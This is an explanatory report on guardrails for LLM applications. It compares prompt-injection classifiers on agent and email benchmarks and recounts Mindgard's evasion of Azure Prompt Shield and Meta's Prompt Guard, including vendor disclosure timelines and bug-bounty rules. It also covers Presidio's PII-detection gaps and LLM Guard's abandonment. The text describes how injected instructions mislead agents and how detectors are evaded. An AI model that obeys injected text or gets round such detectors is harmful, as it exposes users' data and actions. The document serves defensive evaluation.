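Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the current version labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful.

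### Why most alarms can be false

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that a classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of the texts it flags that are attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the classifier.

Suppose an application receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

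- Attacks caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Precision: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

The classifier stops more than ten harmless requests for every attack it catches, and 50 attacks still get through. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the same classifier would have 99% precision. The 0.1% attack rate is an assumption, but any application that attackers rarely target will have this problem.

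Suppose the operator then raises the threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the true-positive rate to 70%. False alarms fall from 9,990 to 999 and precision rises to 41%, but missed attacks rise from 50 to 300.

False alarms matter less if the application sends flagged messages to a slower, more careful check instead of blocking them. In the original example, the second check would process 10,940 messages instead of a million. If it confirmed 95% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, precision would rise to about 64%. Precision would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because the second check may well make the same mistakes as the first on harmless messages.

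### Meta's own tests

Meta tested its classifiers on a private collection of attacks and harmless prompts from sources it had not used in training. At a false-positive rate of 1% on English text, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, the smaller version caught 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%.

This improvement barely shows in the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary measure. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had 0.998. Because AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would block far too many customers, two classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a threshold a company could use.

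Outsiders can't repeat Meta's test because the data is private. The test covered direct jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety features, but not instructions hidden in a document. For hidden instructions, Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading data that may contain planted attacks. At a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for Protect AI's classifier.

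### Tests on an agent's data

An agent reads calendar entries, lists of payments and confirmation messages, which look different from the prompts in most training datasets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on this kind of text. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model or any attack, which guaranteed that every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, reran the calls and labelled every result that had changed as an attack.

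The tasks came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. The first three columns of numbers below show the share of attacks each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that false alarms would stop at each detector's default threshold.

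| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

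A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. Liu measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the detectors agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking the detectors by attacks caught gave a correlation of 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 even between the two agent benchmarks.

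Prompt Guard 2 did much better than its predecessor on both agent benchmarks, but worse on BIPIA. Meta's narrower definition of an attack may explain part of that decline. ProtectAI v2, which Protect AI no longer maintains, caught few attacks on any of the three benchmarks.

PIGuard's results also depended heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless results in the same test. When Liu raised the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks. One of its false alarms, a message confirming a password change, received the maximum score of 1.00.

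An agent usually reads several tool results to finish a task, so a small error rate for each result adds up. If a task needs ten results and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it will interrupt about one harmless task in ten. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, which was enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text with the same form as its training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's main test were not in that training data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email and table.

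PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine, so having seen an attack's wording in training did not help. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. Its developers had trained it on tool results with planted instructions.

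The explanation is plausible, but Liu could check the training data of only these two detectors, because too little was published about the others. The check could also find only exact copies. Some of the measurements are rough because the main AgentDojo test had only 585 harmless results. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore means about six false alarms, and a few unusual messages could move the threshold considerably. Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, but attackers who adapted to a particular detector would lower its catch rate.

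The findings on false alarms are more dependable. Detectors that often flagged harmless results in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench too, with a correlation of 0.67. A company can also measure false alarms on its own data, without writing any attacks, by running the detector on ordinary tool results that it knows are harmless.

Some false alarms are easy to remove. When Liu told one detector, Sheltron, that a text was a tool result, its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Removing field names from AgentDojo's results cut PIGuard's false alarms by two thirds, but PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks at the stricter threshold.

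Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as judges, giving each the user's request and a tool result. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both were small models from 2024, so current ones might do considerably better, at a higher cost per check. Every method Liu tested missed whole classes of attack that differed from its training data.

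### Harmless text about security

A message can discuss an attack without being one. For example, a teacher may ask an assistant to explain prompt injection to a class, or a programmer may ask for help writing a system prompt. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts on such topics and tested seven detectors on them, as well as on ordinary prompts and attacks.

Shire and Kim's best detector reached an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those that Shire and Kim wrote to be especially difficult.

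Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for each of the three detectors they had trained, but none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the public security-related prompts. In one training run, the best detector gave 32% of all the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more, wrongly rating them as very likely attacks. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through many attacks.

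Shire and Kim also ran finished products at their default thresholds. Protect AI's classifier caught 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged 22% of the harmless security-related prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of the attacks and flagged 15% of the harmless prompts. Meta measured a catch rate of 97.5%, but it used a different threshold and a different definition of an attack. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions, and Shire and Kim put only 29% of their attacks in that category.

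Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these false-alarm rates do not predict the rates in an ordinary application. The test is more relevant to a company that teaches programming or sells security software, because it will receive many questions about system prompts, which a shop's chatbot will rarely receive.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

One remedy for false alarms is to include harmless texts that look like attacks in the training data. Shire and Kim found that this eliminated almost all false alarms on the difficult prompts they had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Adding more examples of the same kind did not eliminate this difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples closer to the public prompts would work.

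In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) had better results with a different kind of detector, called a probe, which reads the language model's internal calculations as it processes a text. They first showed how easy a standard test could be. On that test, a detector given only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

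They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: copies of the same conversations without the attack, and text formatted like an attack. Across six models, the false-alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the attack-free conversations, and from at least 92% to at most 16% on the text that resembled attacks. With a threshold based on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

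Those results come from applications included in the probes' training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold. The remedy therefore seems most useful to a company that can train a detector on its own traffic. Meta also recommends further training on an application's own data.

A good test also needs unfamiliar data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes three test sets held out from both training and threshold selection, one of which pairs attacks with harmless look-alikes. If developers choose the threshold on the data used for the final score, that score will be too favourable. Liu set the 1% thresholds this way and notes that it helped the detectors.

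### Deliberate evasion and what the vendors changed

Most of these tests used attacks not designed to evade a particular detector. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried to evade six detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. The highest evasion rates reached 100%, but the average could be much lower.

Hackett and Birch work for Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so benefits when customers worry about their guardrails. Its disclosure pages invite readers to book a demonstration. However, the paper appeared at an academic workshop, and other researchers can download Prompt Guard and check the findings about it.

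Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in March 2024, according to Zarfati's *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (2024). Mindgard reported a weakness in it to Microsoft on 6 June and published a notice 18 days later, according to its *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024).

Hackread's *Azure AI Vulnerabilities Allowed Bypass of Moderation Safeguards* dates the report to March 2024. That is probably the date of Mindgard's separate report on Azure's filter for harmful text, which AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, dates to 4 March. Hackread adds that Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations" by October 2024, a description too vague to show how many more attacks the service stops. In 2025, Microsoft announced Spotlighting, an addition that separates trusted from untrusted input to help detect attacks hidden in documents,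 emails and web pages.

Meta had even less time to respond. Mindgard's *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) lists the report date as 11 March 2025 and the publication date as 13 March. Two days is too short to train and test a new classifier. But other researchers had publicly described a weakness in Prompt Guard in 2024, and SC Media reported at the time that Meta had acknowledged it and was working on a fix. Mindgard gave Protect AI 19 days before publishing *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025).

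According to modelcompare.dev's *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta released Prompt Guard 2 on 29 April 2025. Meta had added training data, including data from its own attacks on earlier versions, and, to make evasion harder, had changed how the classifier processes text. Meta had probably started this work before Mindgard's report arrived, because the release came only seven weeks later and the model card does not mention Mindgard.

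### Whether a bypass is a vulnerability

Mindgard called its findings on Azure "security vulnerabilities", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters*. On this view, a reliable way past a guardrail is a security flaw that the vendor should record and repair, because companies buy guardrails to stop attacks.

The opposing view is that every statistical filter makes errors, so a missed attack is no more a vulnerability than a spam message that reaches an inbox. Meta lists attacks designed to get past Prompt Guard as a known limitation. A vendor also can't fix a missed attack the way LiteLLM fixed its database query. Retraining may teach the classifier to catch one attack but not a slightly different one, and it can make other results worse. Prompt Guard 2's lower score on BIPIA shows that a new version can do worse on some data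 while improving elsewhere.

A classifier that catches 95% of attacks in a test may block some attacks every time and miss others every time, so not every attacker has a 5% chance of success. An attacker who finds an attack that the classifier misses can reuse it and share it with others, which makes a reliable bypass more serious than the average error rate suggests.

A bypass does not always cause harm. If an attack gets past the classifier, the language model may still not follow the injected instructions, or the application may not let the model do anything dangerous. The same bypass could be trivial in a chatbot that recommends films and critical in an agent that can send payments.

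It is probably best to record each reliable bypass with the version it affects, without giving every one a CVE or a fixed severity score. The vendor could then test each new version against the old bypasses and publish the share it catches, along with its false alarms. Customers could see whether the new version had improved, though this would not prove it was safe. The vendor would have to keep the attacks themselves private, or attackers could use the record against anyone who had not updated.

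Customers need such records most for classifiers they download. Microsoft can update Prompt Shields for everyone at once on its own servers, but each user of Prompt Guard has to install the new version. Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2. Its page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has shown about 4.5 million downloads, though that figure doesn't show how many people still use it.

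### What vendors accept as a report

The large AI companies mostly judge a vulnerability report by the harm it demonstrates. Microsoft lists model evasion (changing an input so that a model gives a wrong output) as a type of vulnerability. It rates a case as critical if an attacker can take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to do something, such as click a link.

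Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, compared with up to $30,000 for code injection, a conventional flaw. Prompt injection that affects only the attacker usually earns nothing. The programme covers versions of the Copilot assistant, and its product list does not include Azure's Prompt Shields.

OpenAI (2026) started a separate reward programme for safety problems in March 2026. It accepts prompt injection by a third party if the attack makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify. OpenAI may also accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

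The 50% rule makes reports easier to verify, but it leaves out attacks that could be dangerous. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it on 20 people has an 88% chance of at least one success. The condition about remediation steps also favours problems that resemble code flaws, so it can exclude a reliable bypass that only retraining would reduce.

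Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks from its AI reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It regards them as content problems and asks people to report them through its products, with details of the model and context. The programme does cover attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, so an injection that led to either result might qualify.

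Meta offers rewards for privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, but the program's published scope does not mention Prompt Guard. In the Prompt Guard 2 model card, Meta calls the classifier's weaknesses "vulnerabilities" and invites people to report them. It will consider these reports when it develops future versions, but promises no reward or repair date.

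Rules based on harm work well for finished products such as Copilot, where a researcher can demonstrate an attack by using one test account to steal data from another. They work less well for a guardrail that other companies build into their own applications. The harm occurs in a customer's application, which the researcher usually has no permission to attack. The researcher can show that the classifier misses an attack, but often can't show what the attack would do to a real user.

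## Microsoft Presidio and the limits of detecting personal data

Like a prompt-injection classifier, a PII detector can miss things, but its misses can do harm even without an attacker. If a customer writes a name in an unusual way and the detector overlooks it, the name goes to the model provider. Presidio is one of the most widely used PII detectors. Microsoft engineers built it, although Microsoft describes it as "not an official Microsoft product".

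### How Presidio scores a possible match

Presidio's analyzer runs many small recognizers over a text, each looking for one or more kinds of personal data. The simplest use patterns, which work well for data with a fixed shape, such as email addresses. Some also verify a checksum, such as the last digit of a payment card number, which is calculated from the other digits. Only about one random number in ten passes this test, so it helps Presidio distinguish a card number from an order number of the same length.

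Names have no fixed format, so Presidio normally finds them with a model from spaCy, an open-source package for processing language. The model uses the rest of the sentence to judge whether a word is a name.

Presidio also gives a match a higher score when certain words appear nearby. In an example from API7's *Presidio Guardrails*, a guide for users of that company's gateway, a phone number scores 0.75 after the word "phone" but 0.4 after "call", so a threshold of 0.5 would hide the first number and let the second through. According to Microsoft's *Changelog* (2026), unrelated words could also raise a score because Presidio could find a context word inside them, such as "lic" in "duplicate". Since February 2026 users have been able to require whole-word matches, but partial matching remains the default because it helps with compounds such as "creditcard".

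*Hardening x402* (2026), which uses Presidio to filter payment data sent by AI agents, calls Presidio's scores "heuristic weights", so a score of 0.85 does not mean that Presidio is right 85% of the time. The same paper says that scores for names vary with the spaCy model's confidence. But *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), which tested a multilingual version of Presidio, found that every name scored exactly 0.85. With that version, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove no false alarms about names, and raising it to 0.9 would stop Presidio from detecting names through spaCy.

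### Detection and removal

The analyzer only produces a list with the type, position and score of each match. A second component, the anonymizer, then changes the text. It can delete a value, cover it with asterisks, or replace it with a placeholder, a hash or an encrypted version. It works from the analyzer's list, so anything the analyzer missed stays in the text unchanged.

The removal method determines how well the data is protected. A hash, a code calculated from the value, can't be decoded directly, but someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a computer can hash them all quickly.

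In February 2026 Microsoft changed Presidio to add random data, called a salt, before hashing. The same number now produces a different hash each time, which makes such a search much harder. But a company can no longer use the hashes to recognise a returning customer unless it supplies its own salt, which it must keep secret.

Text with every name and number removed may still contain enough detail to identify someone, such as an unusual job in a small town. *SurrogateShield* (2026) therefore tests redaction tools, including Presidio, with an attack in which a language model tries to infer the hidden information from the redacted text.

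### What 95% recall means

A PII detector's recall is the share of personal data it finds. If a company's messages contain 10,000 identifiers, a detector with 95% recall finds 9,500 and misses 500.

The share of messages that still contain personal data is higher than the 5% of identifiers the detector misses. Suppose the 10,000 identifiers are spread over 2,500 customer messages, four in each, and the misses are independent. The chance that the detector finds all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 460 messages, nearly one in five, would still contain personal data.

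An overall recall figure can also hide poor results for one kind of data. Suppose the identifiers were 8,000 email addresses and 2,000 names. A detector that found 99% of the email addresses would miss 80 of them. It could then miss 420 names, more than a fifth, and still have 95% recall overall.

### What the tests found

Presidio scored far lower on *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which combines ten English datasets. Its recall was 12.7% and its precision 15.2%, for an F1 of 0.139. This was still the highest F1 in the comparison. Piiranha, a model built specifically to find personal data, scored 0.046.

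The table gives F1 scores for five kinds of data, with spaCy's large English model on its own for comparison.

| Kind of data | Examples in the test | Presidio | spaCy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 207 | 0.000 | 0.068 |
| Dates | 151 | 0.133 | 0.102 |
| Email addresses | 119 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Card numbers | 23 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| US social security numbers | 16 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

Jha counted a match only if Presidio marked exactly the right characters and gave them the right type. If Presidio marked "Dr Anna Smith" where the answer key had "Anna Smith", it got no credit, although it would have removed the whole name. The results therefore don't show that Presidio would leave 87% of a company's personal data exposed.

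The low score for email addresses is a reason for caution about the test, since they are among the easiest data to find with a pattern. The test may also explain the zero for card numbers, because test data often contains invented numbers, and a detector that verifies checksums will reject most of them. Presidio's zero for organisations suggests that it was not set to look for them, since the spaCy model found some.

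Precision alone is a poor measure of how well a system protects privacy. Another model in the same test, trained on financial reports, was correct on 70% of the items it marked but found only 2% of the personal data.

Microsoft acknowledges in Presidio's FAQ that "Every PII identification logic would have its errors" and that commercial services often cover more kinds of data than Presidio or detect them more accurately.

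To measure Presidio's recall on its own messages, a company has to label the personal data in a sample of them and count how much of it Presidio finds. If the company labelled 500 identifiers and Presidio found 95% of them, its recall across all the messages would probably be between about 93% and 97%. Microsoft maintains a separate set of tools for such tests.

### Other languages and countries

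There is less evidence for languages other than English. *REDACT* (2026) notes that several well-known tests cover only English, and that another covers 23 languages but uses sentences generated from templates, which vary less than real messages. *REDACT* itself covers 51 kinds of data in 25 languages. It also records whether a text actually discloses personal data, because a message may contain only part of a card number or mention an invented one.

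Presidio's ability to find names depends on the language model behind it. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* describes a set-up in which fourteen languages had their own large spaCy model and the rest shared a small general one. Names are probably harder to find in the languages that shared a model, while a pattern for email addresses should work about equally well in any language. The gateway also has to specify the language of the text it sends to Presidio. API7's example always specifies English, so a company that copied it would have French messages checked as if they were English.

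National identity numbers need their own recognizers, and an update can switch these off. In July 2025, to reduce false alarms, Microsoft disabled eleven of them by default, including those for Australian tax numbers, Indian Aadhaar numbers and Spanish tax numbers. A company that relied on the defaults could have installed the update and stopped detecting its customers' tax numbers without seeing an error. Companies can switch the recognizers back on in Presidio's settings.

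### When redaction does not run

Presidio can only remove personal data from messages that reach it. On API7's gateway, an administrator has to create a guardrail and then attach it to some traffic. API7 warns that an unattached guardrail loads normally but inspects nothing.

A guardrail that fails open can also let original text through when Presidio is busy, even without an attack or a bug. By default, each Presidio container handles one request at a time, and API7's gateway sends every message in a conversation separately, so long conversations from several users can form a queue. If the checks time out and the gateway fails open, it sends customers' data to the provider unredacted.

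These are configuration choices, whereas LiteLLM's logging flaw of March 2026, which could expose callers' keys, was a programming mistake. In both cases, a company can see its application answering normally while sensitive data goes somewhere it shouldn't.

The best check is to send invented personal data through the whole system and inspect both what leaves the gateway and what the logs contain. Presidio deliberately ignores certain social security numbers that appear in published examples, so a tester who uses one could conclude that a working guardrail is broken.

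Logs need the same attention as the provider's copy. API7's gateway keeps the values that Presidio detects out of its logs, but values that Presidio misses can still reach them.

### Reversible redaction

Some applications need the real values back in the model's answer. If a customer asks an assistant to write a letter, the letter should contain the customer's name and not a placeholder. The software can give each value its own placeholder, store the pairs in a table and send only the placeholders to the model. When the answer arrives, the software uses the table to restore the original values.

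The company now has a table that contains only personal data and the labels that replace it. Anyone who obtains both the table and the redacted conversations can undo the redaction. If the company keeps them in one database, a flaw like the one LiteLLM fixed in April could expose both. Encrypting the values instead removes the need for the table, but anyone with the key can recover them.

Microsoft provides only a simple sample of reversible replacement and expects developers to extend it. They have to decide who can read the table, how to keep one customer's values out of another's answer, and when to delete the entries. The safest option is to delete them as soon as the answer is complete, but in a long conversation the model may refer to a person the customer mentioned an hour earlier.

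The restored answer is also sensitive. A log of it contains the real names, even if the log of the request contains only placeholders.

### A service without a login

Presidio does not require callers to log in when it runs as a separate service. Microsoft left out authentication to keep the containers small and let operators choose their own method. It strongly advises against exposing the service to an untrusted network without a login layer, such as a gateway or a reverse proxy (a server that receives requests on another server's behalf). In March 2026, Microsoft added a clearer warning to the project's documentation.

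The service analyses the text each caller sends and returns the result to that caller, so a stranger who reaches it can't simply request other people's messages. The more immediate danger is that the stranger could overload the service so that it can't check the gateway's messages.

A badly written pattern can make Presidio try an enormous number of combinations on some texts, so they take far longer to check than others. Presidio 2.2.362, released in March 2026, limits each pattern search to 60 seconds by default. Operators can set a shorter limit, which seems sensible for a service that handles one request at a time.

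Text sent to Presidio also needs protection because it has not yet been masked. API7's examples use unencrypted connections between the gateway and Presidio. That may be acceptable on a well-isolated private network, but anyone who can capture the traffic there could read the original messages.

Published set-up guides for Presidio differ in which machines they allow to connect. API7's local example accepts connections only from the same computer. LiteLLM's tutorial publishes the ports of both Presidio containers without that restriction, so Docker normally accepts connections from other machines unless a firewall blocks them. For Kubernetes, API7 supplies a rule that admits only approved gateways, but it works only if the cluster's network software enforces such rules. An operator should therefore test the restrictions by trying to connect from a machine that should be refused.

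### Flaws in the packages Presidio uses

Presidio relies on other projects for web requests, encryption and machine learning, and has to update when they fix a flaw. Its changelog lists several such updates. In September 2025 it moved to a newer version of requests, a package for contacting websites, because attackers could make older versions send stored login details to the wrong site. The February 2026 release updated its cryptography package, and the March release dealt with two flaws in the web framework Starlette and two in PyTorch.

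These fixes can take months to arrive. GCVE's record dates the public notice of the requests flaw to 9 June 2025, exactly three months before the Presidio release that lists the update. Companies that install Presidio as a Python package can often update a dependency themselves, but those that run the ready-made containers have to wait for a new image or build their own.

According to API7, the standard Presidio services use the web framework Flask rather than Starlette, so the two Starlette flaws on the list may have affected only users of other parts of the project. Those two flaws are separate from the later one that attackers combined with a flaw in LiteLLM.

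API7 reports that Presidio has moved to a community organisation called Data Privacy Stack, and that the container images at Microsoft's old address remain available but get no new releases. LiteLLM's tutorial still uses the old address, so a company that follows it will get an image labelled "latest" that doesn't include new security fixes.

Presidio has taken sensible precautions against malicious releases. It adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials in September 2025, about six months before the attack that led LiteLLM to do the same, and PyPI's *Presidio Analyzer package* shows a provenance attestation for version 2.2.362. In that release, published on 15 March 2026, the project also pinned its GitHub build tools to exact commits. This kind of pinning blocks the attack TeamPCP carried out four days later, when it redirected Trivy's version labels. According to API7, Presidio's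 containers also run under an ordinary account instead of root.

### An unconfirmed "zero-day"

Every CVE named in Presidio's changelog between February 2024 and March 2026 is in another project's package. Snyk's *presidio-analyzer*, a database entry from about April 2026, lists no known vulnerabilities in the analyzer's own code. These records offer modest reassurance because they rarely cover missed detections.

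*Microsoft Confirms Zero Day Vulnerability in Presidio Data Protection Library*, a post on the vendor hoop.dev's blog, describes a flaw that lets attackers prevent Presidio from masking data. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known, or that attackers use, before a fix exists. The post mentions a Microsoft advisory but doesn't link to it, and gives no CVE number, affected version or date.

Readers can check a reported zero-day by looking for an advisory on the project's security page, a CVE record under the product's name and a matching fix in the release notes. Presidio's changelog contains nothing that matches this one. The same blog's *Microsoft Presidio Passwordless Authentication* describes a built-in login system with biometrics and security keys, but Presidio has no built-in login. Without a CVE record or a statement from Microsoft, companies have no good reason to treat the "zero-day"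 as real.

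## LLM Guard and the end of its maintenance

LLM Guard, a library that uses Presidio to mask personal data, no longer gets updates. Protect AI released the last version, 0.3.16, on 19 May 2025, and the project's code has reportedly been read-only since July 2026. The package still installs and runs, so a company that relies on it may not notice any change. Presidio has moved to a new organisation but still gets updates.

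LLM Guard consists of 35 checks, called scanners, of which 15 are for prompts and 20 for answers. Developers choose the ones they want.

### Three owners in two years

The start-up Laiyer AI published the first version of LLM Guard in August 2023. Co-founder Oleksandr Yaremchuk hoped it would become "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit", according to Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*.

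Protect AI (2024) announced on 31 January 2024 that it had bought Laiyer AI and would sell a commercial version of LLM Guard with more features. Laiyer's models on Hugging Face had over 2.5 million downloads a month, a figure the announcement's subtitle wrongly gave for the free tool. People had downloaded the library itself about 13,000 times.

Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, then bought Protect AI. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) dates the announcement to 28 April 2025 and cites a reported price of about $500 million. The companies completed the deal on 22 July. Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) says Protect AI's staff and technology would become part of Prisma AIRS, a commercial security platform, but does not mention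 LLM Guard.

LLM Guard's development slowed before Palo Alto Networks was involved. The changelog lists 17 releases in the last five months of 2023, seven in 2024 and one in 2025. Protect AI released nothing between August 2024 and May 2025, and the sale became public only three weeks before that gap ended. *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026) describes a familiar pattern in which a company buys an open-source project and development slows, but Protect AI's own priorities are a likelier cause of the early slowdown. The sale may explain why no release followed the one in May 2025.

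Developers kept working on the code for a while. The *LLM Guard* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a change dated 13 October 2025. Protect AI never released that work, so people who installed the package from PyPI did not get it.

### The archive notice

When owners archive a project on GitHub, the code stays public but nobody can change it or respond to problem reports there. Ben, who writes for Grepture, dates LLM Guard's archiving to 9 July 2026. Grepture sells a competing gateway and benefits if LLM Guard's users leave quickly. However, Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, an entry in a directory of security tools, also reports that the project is archived, though it gives no date. It cites a statement from Protect AI that the company no longer maintains the library or its models on Hugging Face.

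Someone who installs LLM Guard from PyPI may never see that statement. In May 2026, a year after the last release, Protect AI's *LLM Guard* page on PyPI still included the words "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". PyPI takes this description from the package, so the owner would have to publish another release to correct it.

Other websites can also mislead users. Langfuse's *Security and Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a tool that monitors LLM applications, still used LLM Guard as its worked example in September 2026. In November, DEV.co's *llm-guard*, an entry in a software agency's directory, rated the project's maintenance "Active" with high confidence, although it listed the last update as December 2025.

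### Known flaws accumulate

After maintenance ends, researchers keep finding flaws in the packages LLM Guard needs. Other projects fix those flaws, but according to Ben, LLM Guard still pins its Hugging Face software to particular versions. Nobody now updates the pins. A company can ignore the pins and install newer versions, but then it has to check that the scanners still work.

As with Guardrails AI, depscope's *llm-guard* rated the package "safe to use" in May 2026. But the developer of an unofficial continuation of LLM Guard lists fixes for two flaws, one critical, in its dependencies.

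A flaw in code that trains models would matter little to a program that only runs them. LLM Guard can run as a separate server, so a company that can't replace it quickly can limit the damage from other flaws by keeping passwords and keys off that server.

### Detection gets worse without any new flaw

A frozen classifier always gives the same score to the same text, but it can miss a larger share of attacks as attackers change their methods. Suppose it misses 10% of familiar attacks and 60% of a newer kind. If the newer kind grows from a tenth of all attacks to half, the overall miss rate rises from 15% to 35% with no change to the software. Moving LLM Guard to another server would not help it recognise new attacks.

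The same happens with passwords and keys. LLM Guard recognises many of them by their format, so it may miss a key from a provider that has since changed its format. Users can fix this by adding a pattern to one of the scanners, if they know the format has changed.

Much of this ageing began before the project was archived. LLM Guard adopted its current prompt-injection classifier in April 2024, and the changelog lists no newer one, so the classifier was more than two years old by July 2026. LLM Guard also pins the revision of each model it loads, so a retrained model would not have reached users without a new release of the library.

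It is hard to say how much worse detection has become. Protect AI reports in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the classifier caught 99.7% of attacks in a test of 20,000 unfamiliar prompts. In Liu's 2026 test on an agent's data, it caught only 0.5%, at a stricter limit on false alarms. Liu used a different kind of text, which the classifier might have handled just as badly in 2024, so the difference between the two results does not show how much detection has declined. Measuring that would require testing the classifier on comparable attacks from successive years, which Liu did not do.

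Ben cites a 2026 report from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, which found that prompt-injection attempts had risen by 340% in a year. The figure is for attempts, not new techniques. Even if LLM Guard's miss rate had stayed the same, it would have missed 4.4 times as many attacks at a company facing that increase.

Anyone can retrain the classifier, because Protect AI published it under a free licence. In *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, Storey and McCardle (2026) retrained it in 56 seconds on an ordinary processor, using 546 examples. Collecting good examples of new attacks and harmless messages, and then testing whether the new version is better, is harder. Protect AI had the advantage of feedback from LLM Guard's users, which it used to build the 2024 version.

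### Who still uses it

Downloads grew as maintenance declined. pepy.tech's *llm-guard* page listed 269,747 downloads over 30 days in June 2026, about 20 times the figure Protect AI gave when it bought the project. That period was shortly before the project was archived, so the number does not show how users reacted.

Many users were not installing updates anyway. Version 0.3.16 had been available for a year, but it made up only 61% of the quarter's downloads. Another 20% were of 0.3.15, in which two scanners removed only the first occurrence of forbidden text if a message contained it twice. Protect AI had fixed this bug in 0.3.16.

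The classifiers have a separate audience, because developers can download them from Hugging Face without using LLM Guard. Figures for them vary widely:

| Classifier | Date of figure | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | December 2024 | 19,850 |
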